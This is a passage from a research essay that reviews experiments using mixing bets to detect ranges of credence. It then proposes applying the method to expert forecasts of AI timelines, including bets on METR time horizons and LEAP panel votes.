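- a rise in the German stock index between the start of the session, before the exchange opened, and about half an hour into trading
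- another student's choice to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect

The break-even probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At each one, the students compared betting everything on the event, betting everything against it and hedging fully. If a student bet everything on one side, the computer skipped the odds that made that side even more attractive. For some bets, the students also used a slider to divide their tickets in tenths, though only about half had time to do this for every event. At the end, an envelope revealed which bet would count.

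Schmidt scaled up the odds so that a bet on the better-paying side was certain to win if that side came up. At a break-even probability of 0.2 for blue, for example, a student who bet on blue won €10 if the ball was blue. A student who bet on red won €10 if the ball was red and the student also drew a number no higher than 25 from the numbers 1 to 100. The full hedge was then an ordinary lottery with a 20% chance of winning.

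### Who mixed at several odds

Mixing at two or more odds is evidence that a person has a range of credences, since someone with a point credence would be indifferent at only one set of odds. The last column below comes from a statistical model that Schmidt fitted to the same choices.

| Event | Students who mixed at several odds | Average length of belief interval in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ball (known chance) | 15% | 0.06 |
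| Dotted ball | 40% | 0.40 |
| Stock index | 32% | 0.37 |
| Partner's choice | 29% | 0.36 |

The midpoints of the mixing intervals were sensible, averaging close to one third for the blue ball and 45% for a partner's defection, when 46% of partners did defect. Students whose midpoints gave their partner a higher chance of cooperating were also more likely to cooperate themselves, but the length of the interval did not predict cooperation. This counts slightly against length as a measure, since Fuster judged the German firms' ranges by whether they predicted anything once the midpoint was known.

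The students then saw ten draws from the urn and bet on a dotted ball again. Only a tenth of the balls had dots. The students' estimates moved towards that figure, and far fewer of them mixed at several odds. This is what should happen if evidence narrows a range, but the lower estimates could explain part of the fall. Someone with the interval [0.02, 0.18] would mix only at 0.1 on this grid, and so would not count as mixing at several odds. Practice could also have played a part, because the repeat always came last.

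Students with more experience of statistics and gambling mixed less on two of the events. A one-standard-deviation increase in Schmidt's experience score cut the share who mixed at several odds from 15% to 5% for the blue ball, and from 29% to 15% for the stock index. It made no clear difference for the dotted ball or the partner's choice. Schmidt suggests that even a known probability can feel ambiguous to someone who isn't used to working with probabilities. The experienced students may also have made fewer mistakes.

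On the slider, students hedged fully in only 8% of cases (a case is one student's bets on one event), although a maxmin forecaster who mixes should always do so. Some may have wanted to hedge fully and stopped short by mistake, but the screen showed the chance of winning under each outcome, so the full hedge wasn't hard to find. Schmidt concludes that most people who mix follow a milder rule, such as variational or smooth preferences. If so, their mixing intervals are probably shorter than their belief intervals, especially with a prize as small as €10.

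### How much 88 students can show

With a sample of this size, each share for an uncertain event has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The differences between the known chance and the two natural events are statistically significant (p = 0.01 for the stock index and 0.03 for the partner's choice). The differences between the natural events and the dotted ball are not (p = 0.27 and 0.13). Schmidt writes that students perceived almost as much ambiguity about the natural events as about the urn, but the experiment can't establish that the two were that close. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the dotted ball and the stock index runs from 22 points more mixing for the ball to 6 points less.

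Schmidt reports that 82% of students mixed at several odds for at least one of the three uncertain events, and 32% for all three. The 32% can't come from the same count as the table, because only 29% did so for the partner's choice, which is one of the three events. Perhaps it includes the slider bets.

A statistical model that allows for noise and several other distortions gives a probability above 99.99% that intervals were longer on average for the uncertain events than for the event with a known chance. The model started from the same assumptions for all four events, so the difference between 0.06 and the other lengths came from the students' choices.

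The exact lengths are less certain. According to Schmidt's appendix, the model estimates 1,144 numbers about individual students from 3,481 choices, or about three choices per number. The estimates therefore rely partly on the model's starting assumptions, which imply an average interval length of about 0.3, close to the estimates for the natural events. The model also estimates that about half of the ambiguity-averse students followed maxmin, but the choices barely affected this estimate, since the model gave maxmin a 50% probability at the start and 51% at the end. A share that high would be surprising when so few students hedged fully.

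The model could rarely identify which students held ranges. It could rule out a point credence for only 17% of students for the dotted ball (at the 90% level) and only 9% for the stock index. The experiment is decent evidence that a group treats ordinary uncertain events differently from known risks, but it provides little evidence about any one member.

### Treating the bets as one gamble

A student who faces nine bets on the same event can consider each one separately (*isolation*) or treat them as a single combined gamble (*integration*). The theory of mixing bets assumes isolation. A student who integrates has no reason to mix at more than one set of odds, however wide the student's range.

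Suppose someone splits 100 tickets between betting on an event and betting against it at a break-even probability of 0.3, and splits another 100 at 0.5. Each bet is equally likely to count. At 0.3, a ticket on the event adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of winning if the event happens, and a ticket against it adds 0.3 points if it doesn't. At 0.5, both kinds of ticket add 0.5 points. The person then switches 10 tickets from against the event to on it at 0.3, and 14 tickets from on the event to against it at 0.5.

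| Change | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tickets onto the event at 0.3 | +7 | −3 |
| 14 tickets off the event at 0.5 | −7 | +7 |
| Total | 0 | +4 |

The new plan is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the probability of the event. The same shift works for any two odds, so an integrating student keeps shifting tickets until at most one bet is still split. The student then only has to decide where to switch from betting on the event to betting against it.

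The binarised quadratic rule gives a forecaster the same decision, so a maxmin forecaster who integrates will switch at the point in the belief interval nearest to 50%.

Integrating the bets also improves the worst-case chance of winning. If the forecaster with the interval [0.15, 0.55] considers the nine bets separately and mixes at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, that chance is 30% overall. The forecaster can guarantee 36% by betting on the event at every break-even probability below 0.5, betting against it at every one above, and splitting evenly at 0.5.

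Schmidt found only three students whose choices matched this complete hedge. The average midpoint for the dotted ball was only 0.06 closer to one half than it should have been. But these checks can detect hedging only by students whose interval includes 50%. A student with the interval [0.10, 0.40] who integrated would switch at 0.4, just like someone with a point credence of 40%, so more than three students may have integrated.

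### One choice or several

Baillon and colleagues measured how much ambiguity aversion disappears when researchers pay for one randomly selected choice. Half of the people who made a single choice preferred a bag of chips with known contents to one with unknown contents, even though the known bag offered a slightly smaller prize. Other groups made that choice twice, once betting on red and once on blue, and a die decided which choice counted. Someone who picks the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contains, because the die selects between red and blue at random, as Raiffa's coin does.

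| Group | People | Chose the known bag every time |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 84 | 50% |
| Two choices, die rolled before choosing | 87 | 29% |
| Two choices, die rolled after the chips were drawn | 87 | 25% |

In two further groups, who made six choices, 25% to 29% again preferred the known bag in the same pair of questions. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people integrated.

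Rolling the die first made no detectable difference, although the experimenters had expected it to give better results. Each person in that group held a sealed envelope containing the question that would count, which should have made it natural to think about one question at a time.

The full pattern of answers rules out the possibility that everyone answered at random, which would also have produced a fall from 50% to about 25%. Someone flipping a coin would pick the known bag half the time in a single choice and a quarter of the time in both of two choices. Random answers would have put about 44 of the 174 people who made two choices in each of the four possible patterns. Instead, 72 picked the unknown bag both times, and only 15 picked the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue.

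The effect was weaker in a follow-up with 215 people, which the pandemic cut short. Random payment lowered the share who revealed ambiguity aversion by 11 percentage points (p = 0.093), suggesting that about a quarter of ambiguity-averse people integrated. In these sessions the experimenters filled the unknown bag after selecting the question that counted, and some theories imply that a random draw then gives no protection against ambiguity. The smaller effect could reflect this timing or the smaller sample.

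Integration can only hide ranges, because it gives nobody a reason to mix at several odds. If people do mix, and not out of caution about an unclear probability, something other than integration must explain it.

### Mixing without ambiguity

People may mix because they aren't sure which option they prefer, or because they aren't paying attention. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, studied mixing between lotteries with known probabilities, so that ambiguity couldn't be the cause. He recruited 900 people online and dropped 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. Two groups used a slider to combine two lotteries into the mixture they liked best. A third group chose between the same two lotteries ten times, and the share of choices each lottery received was taken as their mixture.

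About half of the slider answers were mixtures. That is far more than the standard theory predicts, because someone who maximises expected utility would mix only when exactly indifferent.

Adeney then asked people to choose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Suppose your mixture was 70% lottery A and 30% lottery B. If you really wanted the mixture, you should now put all or nearly all of the weight on it. If the 70% only meant that A usually looks better to you, you should lean towards A again, because the mixture contains some B.

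| Group | Fits noisy choice | Fits a real preference for mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 76% | 15% |
| Ten repeated choices | 78% | 11% |
| Slider, told that their own mixture would reappear | 76% | 24% |
| Expected from random answers | 60–68% | 18% |

Adeney concludes that noise is the main cause of mixing and that less than 15% of observations fit a real preference for it. But among people who knew that their own mixture would reappear, the figure was 24%, which is higher than random answers would produce. Some people therefore do seem to want a mixture when they can recognise it.

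The 76% figure also overstates the evidence for noisy choice, because Adeney's test counts an even split as noisy choice whatever the person does next. Even splits made up about 30% of the mixtures in the first group. Of the other mixtures, his figures imply that about 65% leaned the same way the second time, compared with 55% for random answers.

Other experiments give some evidence that mixing is a mistake and some that it is deliberate. Adeney cites one by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people mixed two sums of money, and more than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum. This is hard to explain except as a mistake or a misunderstanding of the task. But Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that most people who randomised did so consciously and could give coherent reasons. People in their study also mixed just as often when the instructions strongly hinted that the researchers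 didn't want them to.

Even moderate noise in a mixing bet can make someone with a point credence appear to have a range. Schmidt's appendix shows how often someone with a point credence of 50% would choose the full hedge at two levels of noise. Most of the students had noise levels between these two.

| Break-even probability | Noisier student hedges | Less noisy student hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
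| 0.4 or 0.6 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 12% | 0% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 5% | 0% |

If the errors at different odds are independent and the student answers all nine bets, the noisier student has about a 35% chance of mixing at two or more odds without holding any range, compared with about 3% for the less noisy student. Mixing at two or more odds is therefore much weaker evidence of a range when people answer carelessly.

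### What the known chance corrects for

Schmidt's answer to the problem of noise is the blue ball. Its probability was known to be one third, so the 15% of students who mixed at several odds when betting on it give an estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose a share s of students reveal a real range for some other event, and the rest mix by mistake at the rate f. The share who mix at several odds is then

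m = s + (1 − s)f, which gives s = (m − f)/(1 − f).

For the stock index, m is 32% and f is 15%, so about 20% of students revealed a real range. By this estimate, more than a third of the students who mixed did so by mistake, but mistakes still leave a substantial share of the mixing unexplained.

The correction works only if people make the same mistakes about both events, which is doubtful. For the blue ball, the choice is difficult only near one third. Hedging at 0.3 or 0.4 lowers the chance of winning by just 3 or 4 percentage points, but hedging at 0.7 lowers it by 37. A student who can't form any view about the stock index might find most of the choices difficult and hedge each time to avoid deciding, and choices about the blue ball don't measure how often that happens.

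Whether this counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the student is undecided because no single probability seems right, mixing at several odds correctly shows a range of probabilities, although it doesn't show whether the student dislikes ambiguity. If the student is tired or can't do the arithmetic, the student may not have such a range. Adeney's results give some reason to think that lasting indecision is uncommon, at least for known risks. He let people skip a question and accept a lottery they hadn't seen, and they did so for only about 9% of the first slider questions. Even after skipping one, they answered the follow-up 76% of the time.

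### People who turn down a hedge

If people mix because they dislike ambiguity, ambiguity-averse people should like a coin toss that removes it. *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler, 2009) tested this with a "chameleon ticket". A coin toss turned the ticket into a bet on either yellow or white from an urn of unknown composition, so the chance of winning was one half. Dominiak and Schnedler measured how much participants valued each ticket by offering them fixed sums instead. They paid for every choice, so that paying for randomly selected choices couldn't affect the results.

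Liking the coin was not positively related to disliking ambiguity. According to Schmidt, only 16% of people valued the mixed ticket more than the bets it combined. Baillon and colleagues report that 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse people did. Most of the others were indifferent to the coin, and some disliked it.

This is a problem for theories that explain ambiguity aversion by a liking for mixtures, but less of a problem for mixing bets. After the toss, the holder of a chameleon ticket has an ordinary bet on an urn nobody knows anything about, and has to work out that the chance was one half all along. But Schmidt's students could see the full hedge as a lottery with a stated chance. The sample of 35 was also very small, and each choice was worth only about 10 cents.

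People may also turn down a hedge because they don't understand it. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) gave each person one choice. Participants could bet on a white ball from an urn with known contents, with a 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow from an urn with unknown contents. They could also have somebody toss a coin between green and yellow after the draw, which gives a 50% chance. Only 26% chose the coin, while 37% bet on white despite its lower chance of winning.

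In another group, 67% of people took the coin after watching a short video explaining that it gives a 50% chance of winning whichever colour comes out. A further group also watched a video stressing the opposite point, that nobody knows the chance of winning once the coin has landed, and 55% of them took the coin.

The videos added no facts about the payments, so many people must have misunderstood the original description. A researcher who explains hedging badly will therefore fail to detect some of the ranges people hold. But choosing the coin doesn't prove that someone holds a range, because a person whose credence in green is exactly 50% would find the coin as good as either colour.

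### Distorted chances and two-stage lotteries

People often treat a 25% chance of a prize as worth more than half of a 50% chance. This makes spreading tickets over both outcomes look better than it is, even to someone with a point credence. In Schmidt's simulations with a break-even probability of 0.4, this habit raises a fairly careful person's chance of hedging from 5% to 46% if the odds aren't scaled up. That chance barely changes with the scaled odds that the students faced. Scaling is therefore well worth doing, although it doesn't remove the problem for every set of odds.

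Many people also dislike lotteries with two stages. At a break-even probability of 0.4 for the blue ball, the best choice was to bet against blue. That bet paid if the ball was red and the student then won a second draw with a two-thirds chance. It had a 44% chance of winning overall, compared with 40% for the full hedge, which needed only one draw. Schmidt's model estimates that the average student disliked a two-stage lottery about as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning, which is enough to make the hedge more attractive here. At 0.3 the best bet had only one stage, so this dislike alone wouldn't make a student with a single probability rather than a range mix at both odds.

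### Which way the errors push

Noise mostly makes ranges look more common than they are. Uneven treatment of chances and a dislike of two-stage lotteries usually have the same effect, but a weaker one with Schmidt's scaled odds. Integration and failure to understand the hedge make ranges look rarer. We can get a rough idea of the two largest effects by removing false positives at the blue ball's rate, then assuming that integration hid the ranges of half the people who have them.

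| Event | Mixed at several odds | After removing false positives | If half of those with ranges integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted ball | 40% | 29% | 59% |
| Stock index | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Partner's choice | 29% | 16% | 33% |

If only a quarter integrated, as in the follow-up by Baillon and colleagues, the figure for the stock index would be 27%. All of these figures have wide margins of error because the sample was only 88, and they include only people who dislike ambiguity enough to hedge. The errors are similar in size, so the raw 32% may be close to the truth by luck.

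Errors in inferring beliefs from mixing don't cancel for an individual student. A student who mixed at 0.4 and 0.5 may have held a range of credences or answered carelessly, and one who never mixed may have held a point credence or combined all the bets into one.

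## Running mixing bets on AI timelines

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of AI timelines that uses mixing bets or belief hedges. The closest work is Lohn's (2026) proposal, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, to ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that an AI catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know.

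In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You would assign 1/6 to rolling a star, 2/6 to not rolling one and 3/6 to ignorance. An expert could describe arrival by 2040 in the same way, by answering "10% certain it will, 30% certain it won't, 60% ignorant". This looks much like the belief interval [10%, 70%], but Lohn warns that such numbers don't always work as bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined answers from experts who contradict each other.

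Lohn's experts would have nothing to gain or lose from their answers, so an answer of 60% ignorance could be a sincere belief or a show of modesty. Bets could help distinguish the two, but they need an outcome that someone can determine and a prize that is still worth having when it is paid.

### Deciding who won

Schmidt's students could bet on the stock index because a published number settled the bet within the session. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to automate the laborious work of writing and settling forecasting questions relied on regularly published data of this kind, such as stock prices and weather.

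No such number exists for human-level AI, and even the organisers of one survey described their milestone differently. Half of the respondents to that 2025 survey of AI forecasts expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. Epoch AI defines this as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which seems to include robotics. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. If AI could do all office work in 2030 but couldn't fix a sink, a bet that the milestone would arrive by then could win under the second definition but would lose under the first.

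People who try to arrange such bets soon run into this problem. Commenters on the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* discussed settling a bet through Metaculus, a forecasting website. One imagined a case where AI could have automated everything in 2027, but the website wasn't updated to reflect this until 2030. Someone who had bet against early arrival would then win despite being wrong. The website might also shut down or reword the question. Another commenter thought that a system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions and still clearly not be generally intelligent, which would favour people who had bet on early arrival.

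An expert who foresees these problems will adjust for them when dividing the tickets, and the researcher will mistake this adjustment for part of the expert's belief about AI.

### Betting on a vote

One alternative is to let experts decide. In the LEAP expert panel's question about AGI, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. This gives a clear yes or no even if the definition is vague, but the outcome of a bet then depends on the panelists' judgment as well as on AI progress.

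Suppose an expert has a credence p that AGI will have arrived by the date of the vote. The expert thinks the panel will vote yes with probability h if it has arrived, and with probability f if it hasn't. Then

chance of a yes vote = p × h + (1 − p) × f

This equals p for every p only if the panel never makes a mistake (h is 1 and f is 0). The table shows what a researcher would infer from mixing bets on the vote if the expert has maxmin preferences.

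| Belief about arrival | Panel votes yes if AGI has arrived | Panel votes yes if it hasn't | What the bets show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 35% |
| 35% | 90% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 15% to 55% | 90% | 20% | 30.5% to 58.5% |
| 35% | 60% to 90% | 0% to 30% | 21% to 51% |

In the third row, an imperfect panel narrows the expert's 40-point range to 28 points. In the last row, the expert has a point credence about AI but mixes over a 30-point range because the panel is hard to predict.

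A dispute in November 2025 showed how easily people confuse a probability with a predicted vote share. LEAP's first report gave the average expert's chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030 as 23%. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for events. Readers pointed out that the answers were therefore predicted vote shares. LEAP's organisers agreed and changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

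The share of a panel that will call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that progress will be rapid. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might think there is a 20% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone calls it rapid, and an 80% chance that nobody will. If the organisers score answers by squared error, both experts should predict a share of 20%, although their probabilities of rapid progress are 0% and 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too.

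The organisers chose this wording so that they could score the forecasts in 2030 by counting votes, even if people still disagreed about how fast progress had been. But the votes may be hard to predict. The slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One critic thought this scenario was close to AGI, while others told the organisers it had already happened.

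A mixing bet would need a yes-or-no event, such as a majority of the panel voting for "rapid", rather than the share who vote for it. It would also need a panel that still exists on the settlement date. LEAP's organisers planned to run it through 2028, so a bet about 2040 would depend on voters nobody has chosen yet.

### Predicting other forecasters

Researchers can avoid waiting for the outcome by paying people to predict each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The researcher can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios, which are hard to score in the ordinary way.

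The idea is that if you expect the other team to look hard for the truth, your best strategy is to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes. People paid for matching the other forecasters were as accurate as people paid under an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people held to neither standard. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

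The method can also reward a shared guess. In an example from the same paper, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if they all give the same number. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one can gain by giving a different number. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and expects hard work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

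Private information is a more serious problem for AI timelines. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't should leave it out of their forecast. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But almost no one outside an AI company knows about its unreleased models, so those chances aren't independent.

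A researcher could offer mixing bets on the other team's answer, for example on whether its median probability of arrival by 2040 will be above 40%. These bets would settle within weeks, but they wouldn't reveal an expert's probability interval for arrival. An expert with the interval [10%, 70%] might have read the last survey and be almost certain what the other team will say, and so hardly ever mix. An expert with a point credence of 40% and no idea what colleagues think might mix for most of the odds offered.

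### What the prize is worth after arrival

Even if a perfect referee could settle the bet, the expert would have to consider what the prize would be worth once human-level AI existed. Money might buy much more or hardly matter, or the expert might expect to be dead. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* pointed out that it is hard to bet with someone who thinks winning may coincide with the end of civilisation. According to another comment, donating money now could be worth much more than donating it in 2029, especially for someone with short timelines.

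Let k be the value of winning if AI has arrived, divided by the value of winning if it hasn't. At a break-even probability t, each ticket on arrival adds to the chance of winning in proportion to 1 − t if AI arrives, and each ticket against it adds in proportion to t if AI doesn't. For an expert with a point credence p, the values of the two tickets are in the ratio of

p × (1 − t) × k to (1 − p) × t

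The expert switches sides when they are equal, which happens at

t = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If k is 1, an expert with point credence p switches at p, as in the standard theory. If k is 0.5, meaning the prize is worth half as much after arrival, an expert with a point credence of 0.35 switches at 0.175/0.825, or about 0.21. A maxmin expert starts and stops mixing at the points where experts with point credences equal to the two ends of the belief interval would switch. With k at 0.5, the bets would therefore measure a belief interval of [0.15, 0.55] as [0.08, 0.38].

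| Value of the prize after arrival (k) | Where a credence of 0.35 switches | How [0.15, 0.55] appears | Apparent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 |

In the last row, a very unsure expert looks both confident and sceptical. On the usual grid of nine odds, this expert would mix only at 0.1, which isn't enough to show a range. Two experts with the same credence could also appear to disagree strongly just because one of them expects money to lose its value.

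Binarised payment doesn't help if the value of the prize depends on whether the event happens. Schmidt's proof that it removes the effect of risk aversion assumes that winning adds the same utility either way. If it doesn't, a 20% chance of the prize in one future isn't worth the same as a 20% chance in the other.

More bets on arrival wouldn't solve the problem either. An expert with a credence of 0.35 who values the prize half as much after arrival makes the same choices, at any odds, as an expert with a credence of 0.21 who values it equally in both futures. A researcher who knew k could calculate the credence as p = t / (t + k(1 − t)), but would need another source for k, such as the expert's own guess.

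The full hedge also changes if the prize is worth less after arrival. At a break-even probability of 0.3, the standard full hedge puts 30 of 100 tickets on arrival. If the prize is worth half as much after arrival, the expert needs about 46 on arrival to make both outcomes equally good. A cautious expert offered only the standard hedge therefore could not remove the uncertainty in the bet's value.

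The formula also assumes that a maxmin expert judges the bet separately from the rest of their life. Suppose the expert thinks arrival would be a personal disaster, far larger than any prize. If they include this in the calculation, the worst case is always the highest probability of arrival, whichever tickets they hold. With the interval [0.15, 0.55] and k = 1, they would switch once, at 0.55, and have no reason to mix at other odds, so the data would not reveal the range.

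Some differences in prize value are easier to prevent. If the researcher pays out as soon as AI arrives, someone who bet on arrival might be paid in 2030, while someone who bet against arrival by 2040 has to wait until 2041. If an expert with a credence of 0.35 discounts the future by 5% a year, ten years' delay makes k about 1.6 and moves the switch to near 0.47. Paying everyone on the same date removes this effect. The long wait still makes the prize less attractive, which shortens the mixing interval for people with variational preferences.

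### Bets that settle within months

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by using an event that happens soon and is already being measured. One candidate is the time horizon published by METR, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given success rate, such as 80%.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. A bet on reaching three hours by the end of 2026, placed when the survey opened, would have been decided in 18 days.

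Other recent forecasts also settled quickly, often because AI progressed faster than people expected. Todd (2026) collected many of them, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table adds three from the survey that Epoch AI analysed.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
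| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

An event that seems distant can happen early. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

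These errors show that a researcher should choose the threshold shortly before the bets and collect the answers within a few days. Anyone who answered LEAP's question after 8 May could have looked up METR's result. The errors don't show whether the forecasters held ranges, since someone with a point credence can also be badly wrong.

Short-term questions can still be hard to settle. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question had no answer. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which would have changed a bet on reaching 70% from a loss to a win. The researcher therefore has to state in advance which published figure counts, on which day, and what happens if nobody publishes one.

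### From a benchmark to 2040

A near-term bet is useful for studying timelines only if it tells us something about beliefs over longer periods. It might not. Let T be the event that AI reaches the near-term threshold. An expert's probability of human-level AI by 2040 is

P(T) × P(arrival if T) + P(not T) × P(arrival if not T)

Suppose the expert has a point credence of 50% for T, but thinks the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040 is between 20% and 80% if AI reaches the threshold and between 10% and 60% if it doesn't. If these two chances can vary independently, the expert has no reason to mix at several odds on the near-term bet, yet has the range [15%, 70%] for 2040. Conversely, someone with the range [30%, 70%] for T can have a point credence of 40% for 2040 if they think T is independent of when human-level AI arrives.

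AI forecasters disagree about how well progress on benchmarks tracks progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. A person can have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they don't think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI very well. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group whose median arrival date was 2030 would "naively indicate" that human-level AI will arrive around then. But the members who expected it later had forecast the benchmarks about as well.

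A person's attitude to ambiguity probably carries over from one event to another better than the length of their range does. In Schmidt's experiment, differences between students explained 72% of the variation in how close their splits came to the full hedge, or 46% after adjusting for the number of students. Differences between events explained only 1%. Whether a student mixed at several odds depended more on the event. So an expert who hedges strongly on a METR bet would probably hedge strongly on any event they found ambiguous, but the METR bet wouldn't show whether they found the 2040 event ambiguous.

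A researcher could look for a connection between near-term bets and beliefs about 2040 by offering bets on the same measure that resolve after different periods, such as 6, 12 and 24 months. If mixing intervals widen steadily as the resolution date gets later, it becomes more plausible that experts hold wide ranges for 2040. The researcher could also ask experts to state a range, without payment, for each near-term event and for arrival by 2040. If experts who state wider ranges for the near-term events also mix more when betting on them, their stated ranges for 2040 deserve more trust.

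### A study that researchers could run now

The study would first give every expert the same written definition of human-level AI and ask for a probability distribution over its arrival date. Half the experts would give dates for fixed probabilities and half probabilities for fixed dates, as in the AI Impacts surveys. The study would not pay for these answers, because nobody can check them soon.

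The main group would then make nine mixing bets, with break-even probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of three events:

- METR's published 80% time horizon reaching a set length within six months
- drawing a winning ball from an urn with known contents
- drawing a winning ball from an Ellsberg urn, with unknown contents

The urn with known contents measures how often experts mix by mistake, which matters because Adeney found so much noisy mixing between known lotteries. Mistakes are most likely near the probability at which a person would switch. The researcher should therefore use a pilot to choose a METR threshold that the typical expert gives a probability of about 35%, and put 35 winning balls out of 100 in the known urn. With a pilot, nobody in the main study has to commit to a single probability for the METR event before betting on it.

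The Ellsberg urn tests whether the method can detect a range of probabilities in these participants. If they rarely mix on the urn, they may be indifferent to ambiguity, may have misunderstood how mixing hedges, or may be treating all the bets as one gamble. Then a lack of mixing on the METR event would be weak evidence about their beliefs.

Bets on all three events should pay on the same day, so that participants don't favor the urns just because they pay sooner. A prize of $200 would give experts more reason to think than the €10 Schmidt offered. If the researcher scales up the odds as Schmidt did, about half of the participants should win, so prizes for a study with 250 participants would cost around $25,000. Employees of AI companies may know the scores of unreleased models, so they would need a different event or a separate analysis.

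A second group would make only one bet, on the METR event, at odds drawn at random from the same nine. These experts can't combine several bets into one gamble, as many participants did in the experiments by Baillon and colleagues. One bet can't show that a person mixes at several odds, so the study has to compare what share of each group splits their tickets at the same odds. If the second group splits much more often, the main group's results understate how many experts hold ranges. For this comparison, the main group should answer all nine bets, without the shortcut that let Schmidt's students skip some of them.

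### What each view predicts

The three views of the spread in timeline answers lead to different predictions if we treat each as a claim about how experts behave.

| | One distribution is enough | Experts hold ranges | Disagreement and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing at several odds on the METR event | about as rare as on the known urn | clearly more common than on the known urn | about as rare as on the known urn |
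| Mixing at several odds on the Ellsberg urn | also rare | common | no prediction |
| Where experts switch on the METR event | no prediction | often a range, not a point | single points, far apart |
| Timeline distributions | wide for each expert | no prediction | narrower for each expert, and different between experts and question forms |

The first and third views both predict little mixing on the METR event, so we need the timeline distributions to tell them apart. The first view is supported if most of the variance lies within individual experts, and the third if most of it lies between experts, or between those who gave dates and those who gave probabilities.

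Suppose 15% of experts mix at several odds on the known urn, 40% on the Ellsberg urn and 32% on the METR event, which are the rates Schmidt found for a known chance, an unknown urn and the stock index. That would favour the view that experts hold ranges of probabilities, at least for near-term events. If only 15% mixed on the METR event, that would count against this view, because the Ellsberg urn would have shown that the same experts hedge when they find something ambiguous.

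The timelines also allow a test of whether experts express a range of probabilities as a wide distribution. An expert who can't settle on a probability for 2040 might draw a flatter curve. If so, experts with longer mixing intervals should also have wider timelines. A study with about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the two widths.

An 80% chance of detecting the difference between mixing rates of 15% and 32%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 97 people per group. Each expert in the main group bets on both the known urn and the METR event, so that group could be smaller if mostly the same people mix on both. But the comparison with the single-bet group needs more people. If combining the bets cuts the share who split at a typical set of odds from 28% to 14%, detecting the drop takes about 132 people per group, or 264 in total.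 That happens to be the number of LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

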